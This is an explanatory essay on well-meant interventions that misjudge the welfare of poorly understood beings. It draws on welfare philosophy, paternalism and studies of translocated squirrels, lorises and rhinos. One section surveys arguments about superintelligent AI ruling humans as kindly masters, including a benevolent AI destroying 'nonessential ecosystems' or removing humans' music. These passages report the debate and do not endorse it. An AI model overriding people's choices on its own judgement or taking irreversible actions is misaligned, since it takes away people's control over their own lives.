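# Well-meaning interventions that misjudge the welfare of poorly understood beings

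## What it means to act for the good of a being you poorly understand

A householder who wants to get rid of a rat but would rather not hurt it may set a cage trap instead of a snap trap. However, Macdonald (2023) reports in *Mitigating Human Impacts on Wild Animal Welfare* that live trapping may harm rats' welfare more than killing them with high-quality snap traps.

The case belongs to a general type in which one party has the power to change another's life and means well, but cannot reliably tell what is good for it. Pet owners, farmers and wildlife managers are in this position with animals. Doctors, carers and relatives can be in it with a disabled person whose life differs from their own. An AI system that advises people or acts for them is in the same position with its users, because it does not work the way a human mind does.

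Welfare, or wellbeing, means how well a being's life goes for that being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes this from moral goodness. A gift to charity, for example, may be a good act without being good for the giver. An animal's welfare is also distinct from the good of its species. Katz (2025), in *The Ethical Implications of Wild Animal Suffering for Conservation and Wildlife Management*, notes that conservationists capture animals of endangered species, breed them and release them with low chances of survival. This may help the species without helping the released animals.

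### Three theories of welfare

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, following Derek Parfit's 1984 scheme. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the being gets what it wants. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a being for reasons other than the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy.

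One of Parfit's own thought experiments shows how the three theories differ. Suppose a well-meaning agent starts someone on a drug that produces a strong desire for another dose every morning. The dose gives no pleasure, missing it would cause severe suffering, and the supply is free and will never run out. On the simplest desire theory, which adds up fulfilled desires over a lifetime, the agent has benefited this person, because each day now contains another strong desire that is fulfilled. A hedonist would find no change, because the drug adds no pleasure and the secure supply prevents the suffering. Someone whose list of goods includes autonomy would probably call it a harm. All three agree on every fact about the drug and the person, so more observation would not resolve their disagreement.

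Desire theorists can answer this by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, so that a wish not to be an addict outweighs the morning craving. But this doesn't resolve the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of an orphan monk who began his training as a small child and has seen nothing else. Offered work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener, he chooses to stay because he has no conception of what those lives would be like. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, one shaped by a narrow set of options. Desire theorists usually respond by counting only what he would want if he were fully informed. Even this gives a would-be rescuer less licence than it seems to, because on a strict desire theory people benefit only from getting what they actually want. Telling the monk about the garden might therefore help him, but taking him there would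 not help unless he came to want it.

The choice of theory also determines what an observer looks for. Economists came to favour desire theories largely because pleasure and pain are private and hard to compare, while anyone can observe what people choose. Someone studying an animal can similarly look for signs of fear or contentment, watch what it chooses, or track its health and survival. Macdonald adopts a definition that covers several of these, on which an animal fares well when its nutritional, environmental, health, behavioural and mental needs are met and its wants are met too. This is sensible, but it gives no guidance when a need and a want conflict.

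Philosophers also disagree about whether one theory of welfare fits every creature. The most common view is that one does, but some philosophers propose one account for humans and another for other animals, or different accounts for adults and children. If they are right, an agent could understand its own welfare perfectly and still apply the wrong standard to someone else's.

### Paternalism and Mill's objection

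Paternalism is interfering with someone's choices or situation, without their consent, for their own good. Suber (1999), in *Paternalism*, explains why it is controversial: its end is benevolent and its means are coercive. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a more exact analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing, or omitting, Z when:

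- Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
- X acts without Y's consent;
- X acts only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare, or in some way promote Y's interests, values or good.

Dworkin has persons in mind, but the consent condition extends easily to other beings because it does not require a refusal, and Y may be unaware of what is going on. The condition about motive is stricter than ordinary usage. The householder with the cage trap wants the rat spared but also wants it out of the kitchen, and most real interventions mix motives in this way. The word "believes" matters most here, because the act is still paternalism even if X's belief is false and the act ruins Y's life.

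John Stuart Mill made the classic objection in 1859, and much of it concerns knowledge. He argued that each adult cares more about his own wellbeing than anyone else does, and that even the most ordinary person knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than an outsider can. The outsider has to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong and which he is likely to misapply even when they are right. Mill therefore expected that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, it will usually interfere wrongly and in the wrong place. He limited the argument to adults of ordinary understanding, so it does not cover children or animals, though he was not discussing animals here.

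In *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill, one from consequences and one from the absolute value of free choice. He says the argument from consequences can support only a presumption against interfering, never a complete ban on it.

The standard reply to Mill is that people are sometimes ignorant or impaired. Mill himself gives the example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese, even a "soft" paternalist would hold him until they found out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist lets him go, whereas a "hard" paternalist may hold him anyway. Depression strengthens the reply, since people who know they are prone to it might agree in advance to a short restraint. Ordinary quirks of decision-making strengthen it too, since patients are more willing to accept an operation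 when they hear that 90 per cent survive it than when they hear that 10 per cent die.

The reply is correct, but it requires the intervener to judge whether this person is ignorant or impaired, and what he would otherwise have wanted. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler favour "nudges", ways of arranging options that steer people towards their own goals without removing any choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that nudgers may still be mistaken about what others value, for instance when they assume that people prefer health to sugary drinks.

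Mill's argument that people know their own interests best weakens as the outsider learns more. A doctor knows things about a tumour that the patient does not, and a capable AI system might have more information than its user about much that affects the user's life. Mill also thought a person's own way of living is best partly because he chose it, and an outsider's knowledge does not weaken this argument in the same way. If being respected as an independent agent is itself part of someone's good, then measuring added years or income cannot settle whether an intervention left that person better off.

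### From evidence to check

Anyone who acts for the good of another being follows the same steps, whether or not they notice. They collect evidence about the being, use it to form a model of its mind, and estimate from that model how the being would fare under each option. Then they act, and they may or may not check the result.

Take the rat again. The evidence is an animal sitting in a cage, alive and unmarked. The householder pictures a creature that is merely waiting, estimates that alive and unhurt is better than dead, and sets the trap. The picture is where this goes wrong. Macdonald summarises an assessment of six ways of controlling rats, which rated the cage followed by a killing blow to the head as a moderate to severe harm lasting hours. The blow itself rated as mild to moderate, for seconds to minutes. Most of the harm, then, lay in the part that looked harmless, and a householder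 who lets the rat go spares it the blow but not the hours. (The results for snap traps varied widely, which is why the comparison specifies good ones.)

An error can enter at any link, for example when evidence comes from the wrong setting. Perry (2023) argues in *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea* that human preferences depend so heavily on surroundings that no list of values holds in all of them, and that people who think they fully understand their own values will surprise themselves somewhere new. This is a psychology researcher's judgement, not an experimental result, but if it is even roughly right, observing a being in one setting is a poor guide to what it will want in another.

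People's ideas about other minds reflect their prejudices. Macdonald wonders whether people would accept the mass killing of bush babies or colourful birds as calmly as they accept the mass killing of rats, although nobody thinks that drabness or a naked tail affects the capacity to suffer. The estimate of welfare can also rest on the wrong theory, as in the case of the drug. And the action can cause harm that the estimate left out. For example, a fence to keep rabbits out may be worse for them than competent shooting.

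Checking whether the intervention helped is the easiest step to skip. Someone who releases a suburban squirrel in a forest doesn't see what happens to it afterward. A check can also repeat the original mistake. If an agent gave someone Parfit's addictive drug and measured success by counting satisfied desires, the agent would record a success each morning when the person craved another dose and got it.

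### Humans in the animals' place

In an 1863 essay reproduced in the University of Oxford's *Related to Speculation regarding the future evolution of mind (c.1850-1940)*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that man will become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and will probably be better off for it. He reasoned that the machines will depend on people for their upkeep, and that people already treat their animals kindly, giving them whatever experience has shown to be best for them. He even counted meat-eating as a net gain in happiness for the animals, though the people who eat them are not well placed to judge that.

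Nine years later, a character in Butler's *Erewhon* repeats the case for comfortable domestication but now calls it "so dishonourable a future". The wording also changed, so that people now give their animals what they *believe* to be best.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made the best-known version of the comparison in 1970: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, thinks this would be a disaster however kind the machines were. He relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's view that one party dominates another when it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, that is, without being forced to respect the other's interests as the other sees them. A kind master who never interferes still dominates, because he could interfere. Citizens can eventually overthrow a government, but not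 a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Sparrow concludes that research that might lead to a superintelligence should stop.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that domination by a friendly AI might not be so bad. Like such an AI, God could interfere at will and nobody could remove God from power, so by Sparrow's reasoning people should want God not to exist. Anyone who does want God to exist must reject one of Sparrow's premises. This is a fair challenge to the claim that domination is always bad, but it does little to address the worry about misjudgement. Luck's God is omniscient and cannot be wrong about what is good for anyone, while a machine has to work that out from evidence.

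The philosopher Peter Singer, author of *Animal Liberation*, is more hopeful than Sparrow. The Los Angeles Times' *The real AI nightmare* (2024) reports his argument that a benevolent superintelligence outside human control would still produce a better world, in which human interests counted but might sometimes lose out to those of animals or AI. He too takes for granted that a benevolent agent would judge those interests correctly. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) starts from the fact that people combine care for animals with control and exploitation of them, and uses that mixture as a model for judging the risks of superintelligent AI.

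Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the suggestion that AI might preserve humans as humans preserve nature. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls it "a kind of wishful thinking". Their main reason is that they expect an AI to end up with strange desires of its own and no drive like the human one to preserve nature. They also think the human drive is a poor model, because it is selective. People campaign for pandas but let the giant earwig die out. Given the technology, many would alter the screwworm fly, whose larvae eat their way through living animals, so that it caused less pain. An AI with an equally selective drive might keep humans but remove their music or their loneliness.

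The editor of the screwworm may understand the fly perfectly well and simply prefer a different kind of fly, whereas the householder with the cage trap wants what is good for the rat but is wrong about what that is. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue about whether an AI would care about people at all, but an AI that did care could still misjudge what is good for them.

One objection to all such comparisons is that they assume conflict between the strong and the weak. In Nick Bostrom's 2014 parable, a flock of sparrows looks for an owl chick to raise as a servant, and the story hints that this will end badly. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues instead that agents with clashing goals mostly settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference. But that claim is about agents that have power over each other, and a caged rat has no power over the people who keep it.

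### The victims of inaction

The debate about wild animals contains the best case against the view that the powerful should leave the weak alone. Katz writes that most sentient beings alive today are wild animals, and that most of them die before adulthood, after short lives spent struggling to survive. By the few estimates that exist, wild mammals, birds and most kinds of fish together outnumber humans by more than a thousand to one. Wild animals die of hunger, cold, disease and predation without human interference. People don't consider such harms acceptable for humans merely because nature causes them, and Katz adds that many already consider it inhumane not to intervene when a horse is suffering severely.

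These numbers show how much is at stake, but not whether any particular intervention would help. The usual advice is to wait until someone knows more. Katz argues that common defences of waiting fail because suffering this severe is urgent. He thinks a better reason for caution is that some interventions in nature cannot be undone, and an irreversible mistake also rules out better ways of helping that people might have found later. He therefore favours interventions whose risks are especially low relative to their expected benefits.

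An agent can apply part of this test without understanding the other being well, because it can often tell whether an act is reversible before it can tell whether the act is good. The Los Angeles Times column says a benevolent AI might destroy "nonessential ecosystems" to reduce the suffering of wild animals. If that was a mistake, nobody could restore the ecosystems. In contrast, if someone holds the man at Mill's bridge until an interpreter is found, and has misread him, the man is delayed by only a few minutes.

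## Suburban squirrels moved to a forest, and the record of animal translocation

Householders in North America who find a grey squirrel nesting in the attic often trap it alive, drive it a few kilometres and release it in a park or a wood, assuming that it will soon settle in. Capturing an animal and releasing it somewhere else is called translocation, and the public has long considered it the humane way to get rid of a squirrel. For *Movement and mortality of translocated urban-suburban grey squirrels* (2004), Adams, Hadidian and Flyger fitted squirrels like these with radio collars to find out what happens to them.

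### The Maryland squirrels

In the summers of 1994 to 1997, the team trapped 39 adult male squirrels in gardens around Baltimore and Washington, where the animals were damaging property or had annoyed the owners. They kept each squirrel overnight with food and water, then released it deep inside a 2,389-hectare forest of oak and pine near Laurel, Maryland. They tracked the squirrels by radio collar on the day of release and once or twice a week after that. If a collar lay still for four hours, its radio pulse doubled, a sign that the squirrel had died or lost the collar.

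This was a more careful release than most garden squirrels get. The forest was large and full of acorns, and the team spread the animals over five sites to avoid crowding. At one site they recovered four of five collars from the forest floor and lost contact with the fifth squirrel after a week. They searched the area and found that the site was in the middle of a red-tailed hawk's territory, so they stopped using it.

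One collar came off because of a faulty fastener. The other 38 squirrels fared as follows:

| Fate | Squirrels | Median days after release (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Found dead | 9 | 14 (5 to 54), date unknown for one |
| Probably dead | 10 | 15 (2 to 32), date unknown for one |
| Disappeared | 18 | 11 (1 to 88) |
| Still tracked when monitoring ended | 1 | 91 |

Thirty-seven of the 38 squirrels, or 97 per cent, died or disappeared within 88 days. Between 9 and 37 of them died. If all ten probable deaths were real, half the squirrels died, and the fate of nearly all the others is unknown. The 97 per cent figure is easy to mistake for a death rate. Humane World for Animals, an American animal welfare group, quotes it accurately but then writes that other species show "similarly poor survival rates".

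One of the 18 squirrels that disappeared had moved about 1.6 km from its release site, stayed there for two weeks and vanished on 20 June 1995. On 23 July the team found it 6.4 km from the release site, eating birdseed among other squirrels in a garden in the town of Bowie, the kind of place people had removed it from. It stayed until 7 August and then vanished for good. Four others settled in the forest for 54 to 88 days and left in September, when squirrels often disperse anyway. Some of the missing animals probably died out of radio range, but they should not all be counted as dead.

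Adams and colleagues excluded the squirrels whose fate was uncertain and found that 7 of the remaining 17, or 41 per cent, died in the first month. In wild populations of the species, about half the animals die each year, or roughly 6 per cent a month at a constant rate. The exclusion could exaggerate mortality, because a squirrel that leaves the area alive may not be counted, while one found dead is. But even if every excluded squirrel survived the month, 7 deaths among all 38 is 18 per cent, about three times the normal monthly rate.

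Hunger does not seem to explain it, because the team saw the moved squirrels feeding. They suspected predators, and found one collar at the entrance to a fox den. A squirrel trapped and released on the same spot runs straight to the nearest den. The moved squirrels ran some distance over open ground before climbing a tree, and some stayed exposed in the canopy after dark. Hadidian later told Humane World for Animals that a squirrel in its own garden knows where to flee: "They have a map in their head of where they live." Resident squirrels also attack newcomers. The people who chose a forest for the squirrels were right about the trees and acorns, but they overlooked the animals' knowledge of a particular place and the squirrels already living in the new one.

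The study was limited to adult males released in summer or early autumn. Adams and colleagues think that females or younger squirrels might do better, and that winter releases might go worse. They also did not track squirrels already living in the forest at the same time for comparison. Instead they cite a 1974 thesis by B. Hougart, who put similar collars on eight squirrels in a nearby park and released them in their own home ranges. All eight were alive and still there a year later. This makes it unlikely that the collars killed the moved squirrels, but eight animals in another place and decade are a weak control.

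Adams and colleagues recommend fitting a one-way door where possible, so that the squirrel can leave the attic but not return. The householder then seals the gap, and the squirrel keeps the home range it knows. This also helps the householder, because removing a squirrel leaves a vacancy that another soon fills. It also spares the squirrels already in the forest, which may otherwise face new diseases and more competition. When an experimenter released extra rats into city blocks in Baltimore in the 1940s, the number of rats in those blocks fell. A one-way door will not keep a squirrel off a bird feeder. Its main advantage is that the squirrel stays in a home range it chose itself, so the householder needs to know very little about what makes a good home for a squirrel.

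### Later studies of squirrels

Later work suggests that the Maryland result is at the bad end of the range. For *Rural selection drives the evolution of an urban–rural cline in coat color* (2023), Cosentino, Vanek and Gibbs moved 76 grey squirrels of both sexes from parks in Syracuse, New York. They released half in other city parks and half in woods 22 to 30 km away to test whether black or grey fur helps a squirrel survive. Estimated survival was in line with the normal annual rate for the species, except among black squirrels in the rural woods, whose risk of death was eight times that of grey-furred squirrels released there.

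These estimates depend heavily on what counts as a death. Cosentino and colleagues recorded 16 confirmed or probable deaths. Another 36 collars gave a death signal with no other sign of a dead squirrel, and 19 squirrels went missing. The main analysis does not count the 36 as deaths, because some of those squirrels had probably slipped their collars. That seems right, but the survival figures could be too high. In Maryland, the same uncertainty means that survival could have been higher than estimated, because the evidence for most of the ten "probable" deaths was a collar on the ground, sometimes with what looked like tooth marks.

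Bosson, Palme and Boonstra (2013), in *Assessing the impact of live-capture, confinement, and translocation on stress and fate*, compared translocated grey squirrels with a control group. Ten per cent of the translocated squirrels died and none of the controls did, although the overall fates of the two groups were the same. The translocated squirrels explored more at first, but after two weeks their movements were similar to the controls'. The researchers found no lasting effect on stress hormones or body mass, though they recaptured few animals.

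Red squirrels may find moving harder, because each one defends a territory containing the store of cones it needs for the winter. For *Using a substitute species to inform translocation of an endangered territorial mammal*, Morandini and Koprowski (2023) moved 54 of them in Arizona as stand-ins for a closely related subspecies too rare to experiment on. The estimated chance of surviving 60 days was 48 per cent. In 20 of the 48 cases where the researchers could watch the first week, a resident chased the newcomer away from the release site. Two squirrels moved only 900 metres returned to their own territories within hours.

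None of these studies found that moving a squirrel did it any good, and losses were heavy in both the Maryland and Arizona forests. Taken together, though, the studies do not support the idea that moving a squirrel is almost always fatal.

### Measuring moved animals against residents

A death rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many animals would have died anyway. Dorcas compared ten relocated box turtles in North Carolina with ten resident ones. Five of the relocated turtles died or disappeared, but none of the residents did. This count combines deaths and disappearances, as the squirrel figure does, but the residents' results show that neither was usual for turtles in that area.

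Gross, Wilson and Wolak (2023), in *The fitness consequences of wildlife conservation translocations*, started from 6,906 articles and pooled 821 such comparisons from 171 studies, covering 101 species. Each comparison was between moved animals and wild residents at the release site, on survival, growth, reproduction, body condition or movement. Most came from conservation programmes that add animals to an existing population, though Gross and colleagues also screened papers on animals moved because of conflict with people.

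The pooled odds ratio was 0.36, where 1 would mean no difference between moved animals and residents. Gross and colleagues express this as 64 per cent lower odds that moved animals will outperform residents. The 95 per cent credible interval was 0.16 to 0.66, which means the true ratio very probably lies in that range if the statistical model is right.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If moving made no difference, a moved animal would outperform a resident half the time, which is odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying these odds by 0.36 gives 0.36 to 1, and dividing 0.36 by 1.36 turns them back into a chance. On this reading, a moved animal does better than a resident about 26 per cent of the time, and the two ends of the interval give about 14 and 40 per cent.

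It does not follow that moving animals cuts their survival by 64 per cent. Only 349 of the 821 comparisons were about survival at all. And when an odds ratio does describe survival, its meaning depends on how well the residents do:

- If residents have a 50 per cent chance of surviving the year, a ratio of 0.36 implies 26 per cent for moved animals, or about half as many survivors.
- If residents have a 90 per cent chance (odds of 9 to 1), the same ratio implies odds of 3.24 to 1, so that 76 per cent of the moved animals survive.

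Gross and colleagues also report a probability of 0.001 that moved animals do at least as well as residents on average. Readers could even more easily mistake this figure for the chance that any particular moved animal will do well.

The result is also less secure than the interval suggests. Gross and colleagues identified 56 comparisons as outliers. When they removed these, the effect shrank and its interval included no difference. They kept the outliers in the final analysis because they had checked them and found no errors. This is a reasonable choice, but it means that much of the conclusion depends on about 7 per cent of the data. On the other hand, researchers are less likely to publish failed translocations than successful ones, so the true gap may be wider than the published one.

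Fish supplied 342 of the comparisons and mammals only 91, but the deficit was similar across classes of animal and did not clearly depend on whether the animals came from the wild or from captivity. This supports a presumption that a relocated mammal will do worse than the residents of its new habitat, but not a precise forecast. The comparison with residents also does not show how the animal would have fared if it had stayed where it was. If its old habitat is about to be built over, moving may still leave it better off, even if it does worse than the residents.

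### Preparing animals for release

Gross and colleagues use "enrichment" to mean anything that helps an animal cope with captivity or release. Managers who move animals may train them to avoid predators, house them with experienced companions, keep them in more natural enclosures or shorten their time in captivity. They may also use a soft release, in which the animal spends time in a pen at the new site or gets food and shelter there. A hard release provides none of this support.

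Some of the pooled studies compared both prepared and unprepared animals with the same residents. The odds ratio was much higher for prepared animals (0.75, interval 0.008 to 9.36) than for unprepared ones (0.06, interval 0.002 to 1.06), but the intervals are so wide that prepared animals might do far worse than residents or far better. Gross and colleagues also had too few studies to tell which kinds of preparation help. Their result is a good reason to try enrichment and to keep measuring whether it works.

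*Evaluating the performance of conservation translocations in large carnivores across the world* (Thomas, van der Merwe and colleagues, 2023) covers 297 animals of 18 species, including lions, cheetahs and wolves, released in 22 countries between 2007 and 2021. After six months, 82 per cent of those given a soft release were still alive in the wild, against 60 per cent of those given a hard release. The projects did not assign animals to the two methods at random, and soft releases cost more, so better funding may account for some of the gap. But the advantage remained when Thomas and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, origin and fencing.

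Keeping animals in a pen before release doesn't guarantee success. Morandini and Koprowski kept 12 of their red squirrels for five days in an enclosure stocked with cones and peanuts and detected no benefit, but with so few animals they could easily have missed one. Five days in a cage may also teach a squirrel little about where its neighbours live. And preparation cannot make up for an unsuitable site, which was the problem for slow lorises released in Bangladesh and black rhinos in Kenya.

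### Translocations that went well

Some translocations succeed. Thomas and colleagues, who counted recapture as failure, found that 66 per cent of the large carnivores survived in the wild for at least six months. Among those born in captivity, 64 per cent did, twice the 32 per cent that an earlier review found for releases before 2007. Reviews of vertebrates have put the success rate between 26 and 67 per cent, partly because the reviewers defined success differently. For European ground squirrels moved for conservation, *Rise and fall* reports a survival rate of 79 per cent after two months. None of these figures comes with a matching rate for resident animals, so they show that many moved animals live, but not how much the move harmed them.

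The red-cockaded woodpecker provides a stronger case, because researchers followed both moved and local birds for decades. Lewanski, Linderoth and colleagues (2025), in *Translocations contribute to population rescue in an imperiled woodpecker*, studied a small, isolated population at an air force range in Florida. Between 1998 and 2016, managers brought in 54 birds from six other populations. Thirty-eight became established, meaning they appeared in at least one census after a breeding season, and 34 of those nested. The moved birds had annual survival nearly 10 per cent higher than that of birds with no moved ancestors, and those that bred left more young over their lives. The population grew from a low of 73 in 2005 to 172 in 2021, and by 2022 almost every bird in it had some ancestry from the moved birds. Managers had also begun improving the habitat in 1997, so the moved birds do not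 account for all of the growth.

Translocated raccoons have survived well in some studies and poorly in others, so knowing the species is evidently not enough to predict the outcome. Adams and colleagues cite a 1999 study in Illinois in which suburban and rural raccoons moved to a forest preserve survived as well as the residents. The researchers thought that a mild autumn and plentiful food and cover from nearby crops might have helped. *Dispersal And Survival Of Translocated Raccoons In Kentucky* (Wright, 1977) estimated that raccoons brought from Florida and released in spring had less than a 10 per cent chance of living until November. The Wisconsin Humane Society cites a third study, in which half of the relocated city raccoons died within three months.

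### Animals moved because of conflict with people

People moved the woodpeckers to Florida because a population there needed them, but moved the Maryland squirrels to the forest to get them out of the garden. The record looks worse for animals that, like the squirrels, were moved because people didn't want them nearby. Conservation Evidence's *Translocate problem mammals away from residential areas* summarises eleven studies, six of which measured survival. In one study, grizzly bears moved away from conflict survived less well than bears left in place. In another, fewer than half of the black bears moved for this reason were alive after a year. In two of three studies, white-tailed deer moved from urban sites had lower survival than deer left alone.

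The comparison is loose because the bear figure covers a year and the carnivore figure six months, and nobody has moved matched groups of animals for the two reasons. The Illinois raccoons also show that an animal from the suburbs can do well. Still, a difference would not be surprising, because a conservation team can first consider where an animal could live, then choose the season, the site and the individuals. Much of that is already fixed when the aim is to remove a particular bear from a particular town.

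Massei, Quy and colleagues (2010) reviewed moves of wild mammals, with an emphasis on problem animals, in *Can translocations be used to mitigate human–wildlife conflicts?* They found that people see the method as humane but have rarely monitored the animals afterwards. Some animals set off for home, and others resume the same nuisance behaviour at the new site. Very few studies recorded whether the original conflict ended. *An evaluation of large carnivore translocations into free-range environments in Namibia* (2016) makes a similar complaint about moves of carnivores that kill livestock.

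Massei and colleagues suggest that the main test of success should be whether the move solves the problem. They also want managers to consider humaneness, but by the main test alone, moving a squirrel to a forest could count as a success even if the squirrel died there unseen.

### Surviving and faring well

Most of these studies measure survival, which is the easiest thing to learn from a radio collar. Survival matters to welfare, since an animal that dies loses any good life it would have had. But it is a crude measure, because it counts all survivors the same, whatever their condition. Massei and colleagues note that animals that survive a move may be malnourished or dehydrated, or have weakened immune systems. Morandini and Koprowski found that red squirrels lost weight after moving. One went from 280 to 255 grams in five days of wandering.

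Survival figures also leave out what happens before release. Bosson and colleagues found that grey squirrels are extremely sensitive to capture, handling and confinement, and that stress hormones peaked higher in squirrels trapped in the sun than in those trapped in the shade. As with the rat in the cage trap, some of the harm occurs while the animal appears unhurt. A householder who has to trap a squirrel can at least put the trap in the shade.

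Counting offspring is not a reliable way to measure an animal's welfare. Gross and colleagues cite a study of desert tortoises in which the moved animals were as healthy as the residents and as likely to be alive after four years. Yet the moved males had fathered none of the 92 young whose paternity the researchers could establish. This is a serious failure for a programme meant to strengthen the population, and it could not be seen in the survival figures. It is much less clear whether it was bad for the tortoises. Biologists are interested in survival, growth and reproduction because they indicate how much an animal contributes to the next generation, but an animal that contributes nothing can still have a good life.

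An animal's behaviour may be better evidence of what it wants. Of the 19 Maryland squirrels that the team did not class as dead or probably dead, 18 left the forest. More would probably have stayed if people had picked the right home for them. This evidence is ambiguous too, since resident squirrels may have driven some of them out, and a squirrel that left to look for its old garden might have become content in the forest if it had stayed a few months.

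### Good for the species, bad for the animal

Cope, McArthur and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of factors affecting wildlife survival during rehabilitation and release*, point out that people involved with the same animal can define success differently. For someone who nurses an injured animal, success may be its recovery and release. For the animal, it could be long-term survival in the wild and successful breeding. For the population, it could mean persisting without newcomers bringing in disease or harmful genes. The carer's definition is met on the day of release, before the animal has been exposed to the risks of living in the wild.

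The woodpecker programme was a success for the population, which more than doubled from its low point, but 16 of the 54 birds never appeared in a census at the new site. About a third of the large carnivores died or had to be recaptured within six months. Observers saw only 37 per cent of them mating, raising a cub or accompanying a member of the opposite sex, though Thomas and colleagues think this figure is probably too low. Gross and colleagues say that moved animals can benefit a population even if they do worse than the residents. Once the original threat has gone, a few survivors may bring in genetic variety that a small population lacks. A manager can therefore accept many deaths among the animals she moves and still be right that the move helps the species.

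When animals are moved to help their species, some people would accept the deaths of some animals in exchange for that benefit, and others would not. Grey squirrels are among the most common nuisance mammals in North America, and nobody drives one to a forest to help its species. People do it to get rid of the squirrel without hurting it, so if the squirrel dies, no benefit to the species offsets its death.

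## Slow lorises in Bangladesh and black rhinos in Kenya: two unsuitable release sites

Wildlife agencies employ vets and ecologists to inspect release sites, which a householder who drives a squirrel to a forest has no practical way to do. Yet animals released by professionals have also died at unsuitable sites. Seven of nine slow lorises that rescuers released in a national park in Bangladesh died within six months. The park was probably already full of lorises. In 2018, the Kenyan authorities moved eleven black rhinos to a new sanctuary where the water was too salty for them, and all eleven were dead within two months.

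### Nine lorises in Lawachara

Slow lorises are small nocturnal primates of South and South-East Asia, with large eyes and a venomous bite. Traffickers sell them as pets, photo props for tourists and ingredients for traditional medicine. They are easy to catch because they freeze when threatened. Authorities confiscate many of them, and someone then has to decide where they should go.

*A new home is a death trap* (Al-Razi et al., 2026) reports on nine Bengal slow lorises released in Lawachara National Park, a 1,250-hectare forest in north-eastern Bangladesh, between July 2022 and September 2023. The preparation was fairly careful. According to Prothom Alo's *7 of 9 slow lorises released into forest die*, the team checked each animal for injuries and illness, kept underweight ones at a rescue centre in the park until they recovered, and used cameras to monitor how they moved and ate at night.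 The researchers fitted every loris with a radio transmitter and tracked the group for 138 nights over eight months.

Three lorises died within ten days. Four more died within six months, the last of them, a male called Anu, on day 179. Only two, Darwin and Nishat, lived longer. The researchers could examine four of the seven bodies, and all four had bite wounds from other lorises on the head, face or fingers. The other three were too decomposed for the researchers to determine a cause of death.

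The attackers were most likely lorises that already lived there. Slow lorises, the only venomous primates, defend their territories fiercely, sometimes to the death, so a loris released on occupied ground is an intruder from its first night. Some of the attackers may also have been rescued animals, because the park had taken in many lorises before. Mongabay's *Out of captivity into conflict slow lorises struggle to survive after release* (2026) gives 14 in the three years before the study, and Prothom Alo gives 19 between July 2020 and March 2023, an overlapping period.

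None of the five lorises released near the rescue centre survived, while two of the four released elsewhere did. This fits the researchers' suspicion that repeated releases had crowded the area around the centre. But if location made no difference, both survivors would come from the four released elsewhere about one time in six.

The survivors also ranged significantly more widely than the animals that died. Al-Razi and colleagues estimated that the surviving male spent 95 per cent of his time within an area of 187.7 hectares, and the surviving female within 57.5 hectares. They suggest that the survivors did well because they got away from defended territories. That is plausible, but an animal that dies in its first ten days has had little time to explore, so early death may partly explain the small ranges.

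Lorises that had spent longer in captivity survived for fewer days. They may have lost skills or fitness there. But the centre held underweight animals until they recovered, so those that stayed longer may also have been weaker to begin with. Richard Moore, an adviser to an Indonesian group that has released Javan slow lorises for 15 years, told Mongabay that his group has seen the same pattern. He recommends releasing each animal as soon as it meets strict health and behavioural criteria. The zoologist Habibon Naher wants rescuers to observe animals in a semi-natural enclosure before release, which is hard to combine with Moore's advice because it would prolong their captivity.

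Nine animals are too few to give a reliable death rate. With two survivors out of nine, the true six-month survival rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 60 per cent. The researchers also had no group of resident animals for comparison. The bite wounds are stronger evidence than the death rate because they show directly what killed at least four of the animals.

### Why rescuers chose Lawachara

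Hassan Al-Razi, who led the study, says that people in Bangladesh often select forest release sites for "logistical convenience rather than ecological suitability", and that some forests have become dumping grounds as a result. Lawachara, the country's flagship release site, had a rescue centre inside it. He thinks it probably has no room left for more lorises.

Al-Razi told Prothom Alo that wildlife rescue has in many cases become a way of showing off. The primatologist Anna Nekaris, the study's senior author, says in Anglia Ruskin University's *The wild can be ‘death trap’ for rescued animals* that people often release rescued animals because the public expects it. A photograph of a loris being released satisfies that expectation regardless of what happens to the animal afterwards.

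Jahidul Kabir, a senior official at the Bangladesh Forest Department and a co-author of the study, says the department has rigorous release protocols for tigers and elephants but none for slow lorises. He now wants one, starting with an assessment of how many lorises Lawachara holds and how many it can support. Another official there cited a shortage of staff and money, which probably made some of the convenient choices necessary.

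The belief that lorises belong in deep forest can also lead people to capture them. Mongabay describes people who find a loris at the edge of a forest, assume it is lost and catch it to move it somewhere wilder. According to Prothom Alo, some of the animals in the study came from gardens around people's homes, where they may not have needed rescuing.

Moore says that in Java, released lorises often survive better in plantations and regrown forest than in primary forest, which people have never cleared. Traded lorises, he says, are more likely to come from gardens, plantations and forest edges, where they are easier to catch, so they may be more comfortable in such places. A plantation would seem the worse choice to someone who pictures wild animals living in untouched jungle. Moore gave no figures, and he warns that these habitats may also expose lorises to more danger from people. His observation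 does not explain the deaths in Lawachara, where loggers removed most of the old forest long ago.

Some rescuers have made more basic mistakes. *Improper Primate Release Fuels Interspecific Mating* (2025) reports that people in Bangladesh released an Assamese macaque and a capped langur outside their species' natural ranges, probably because they had misidentified the animals. Both joined groups of other species and mated with them.

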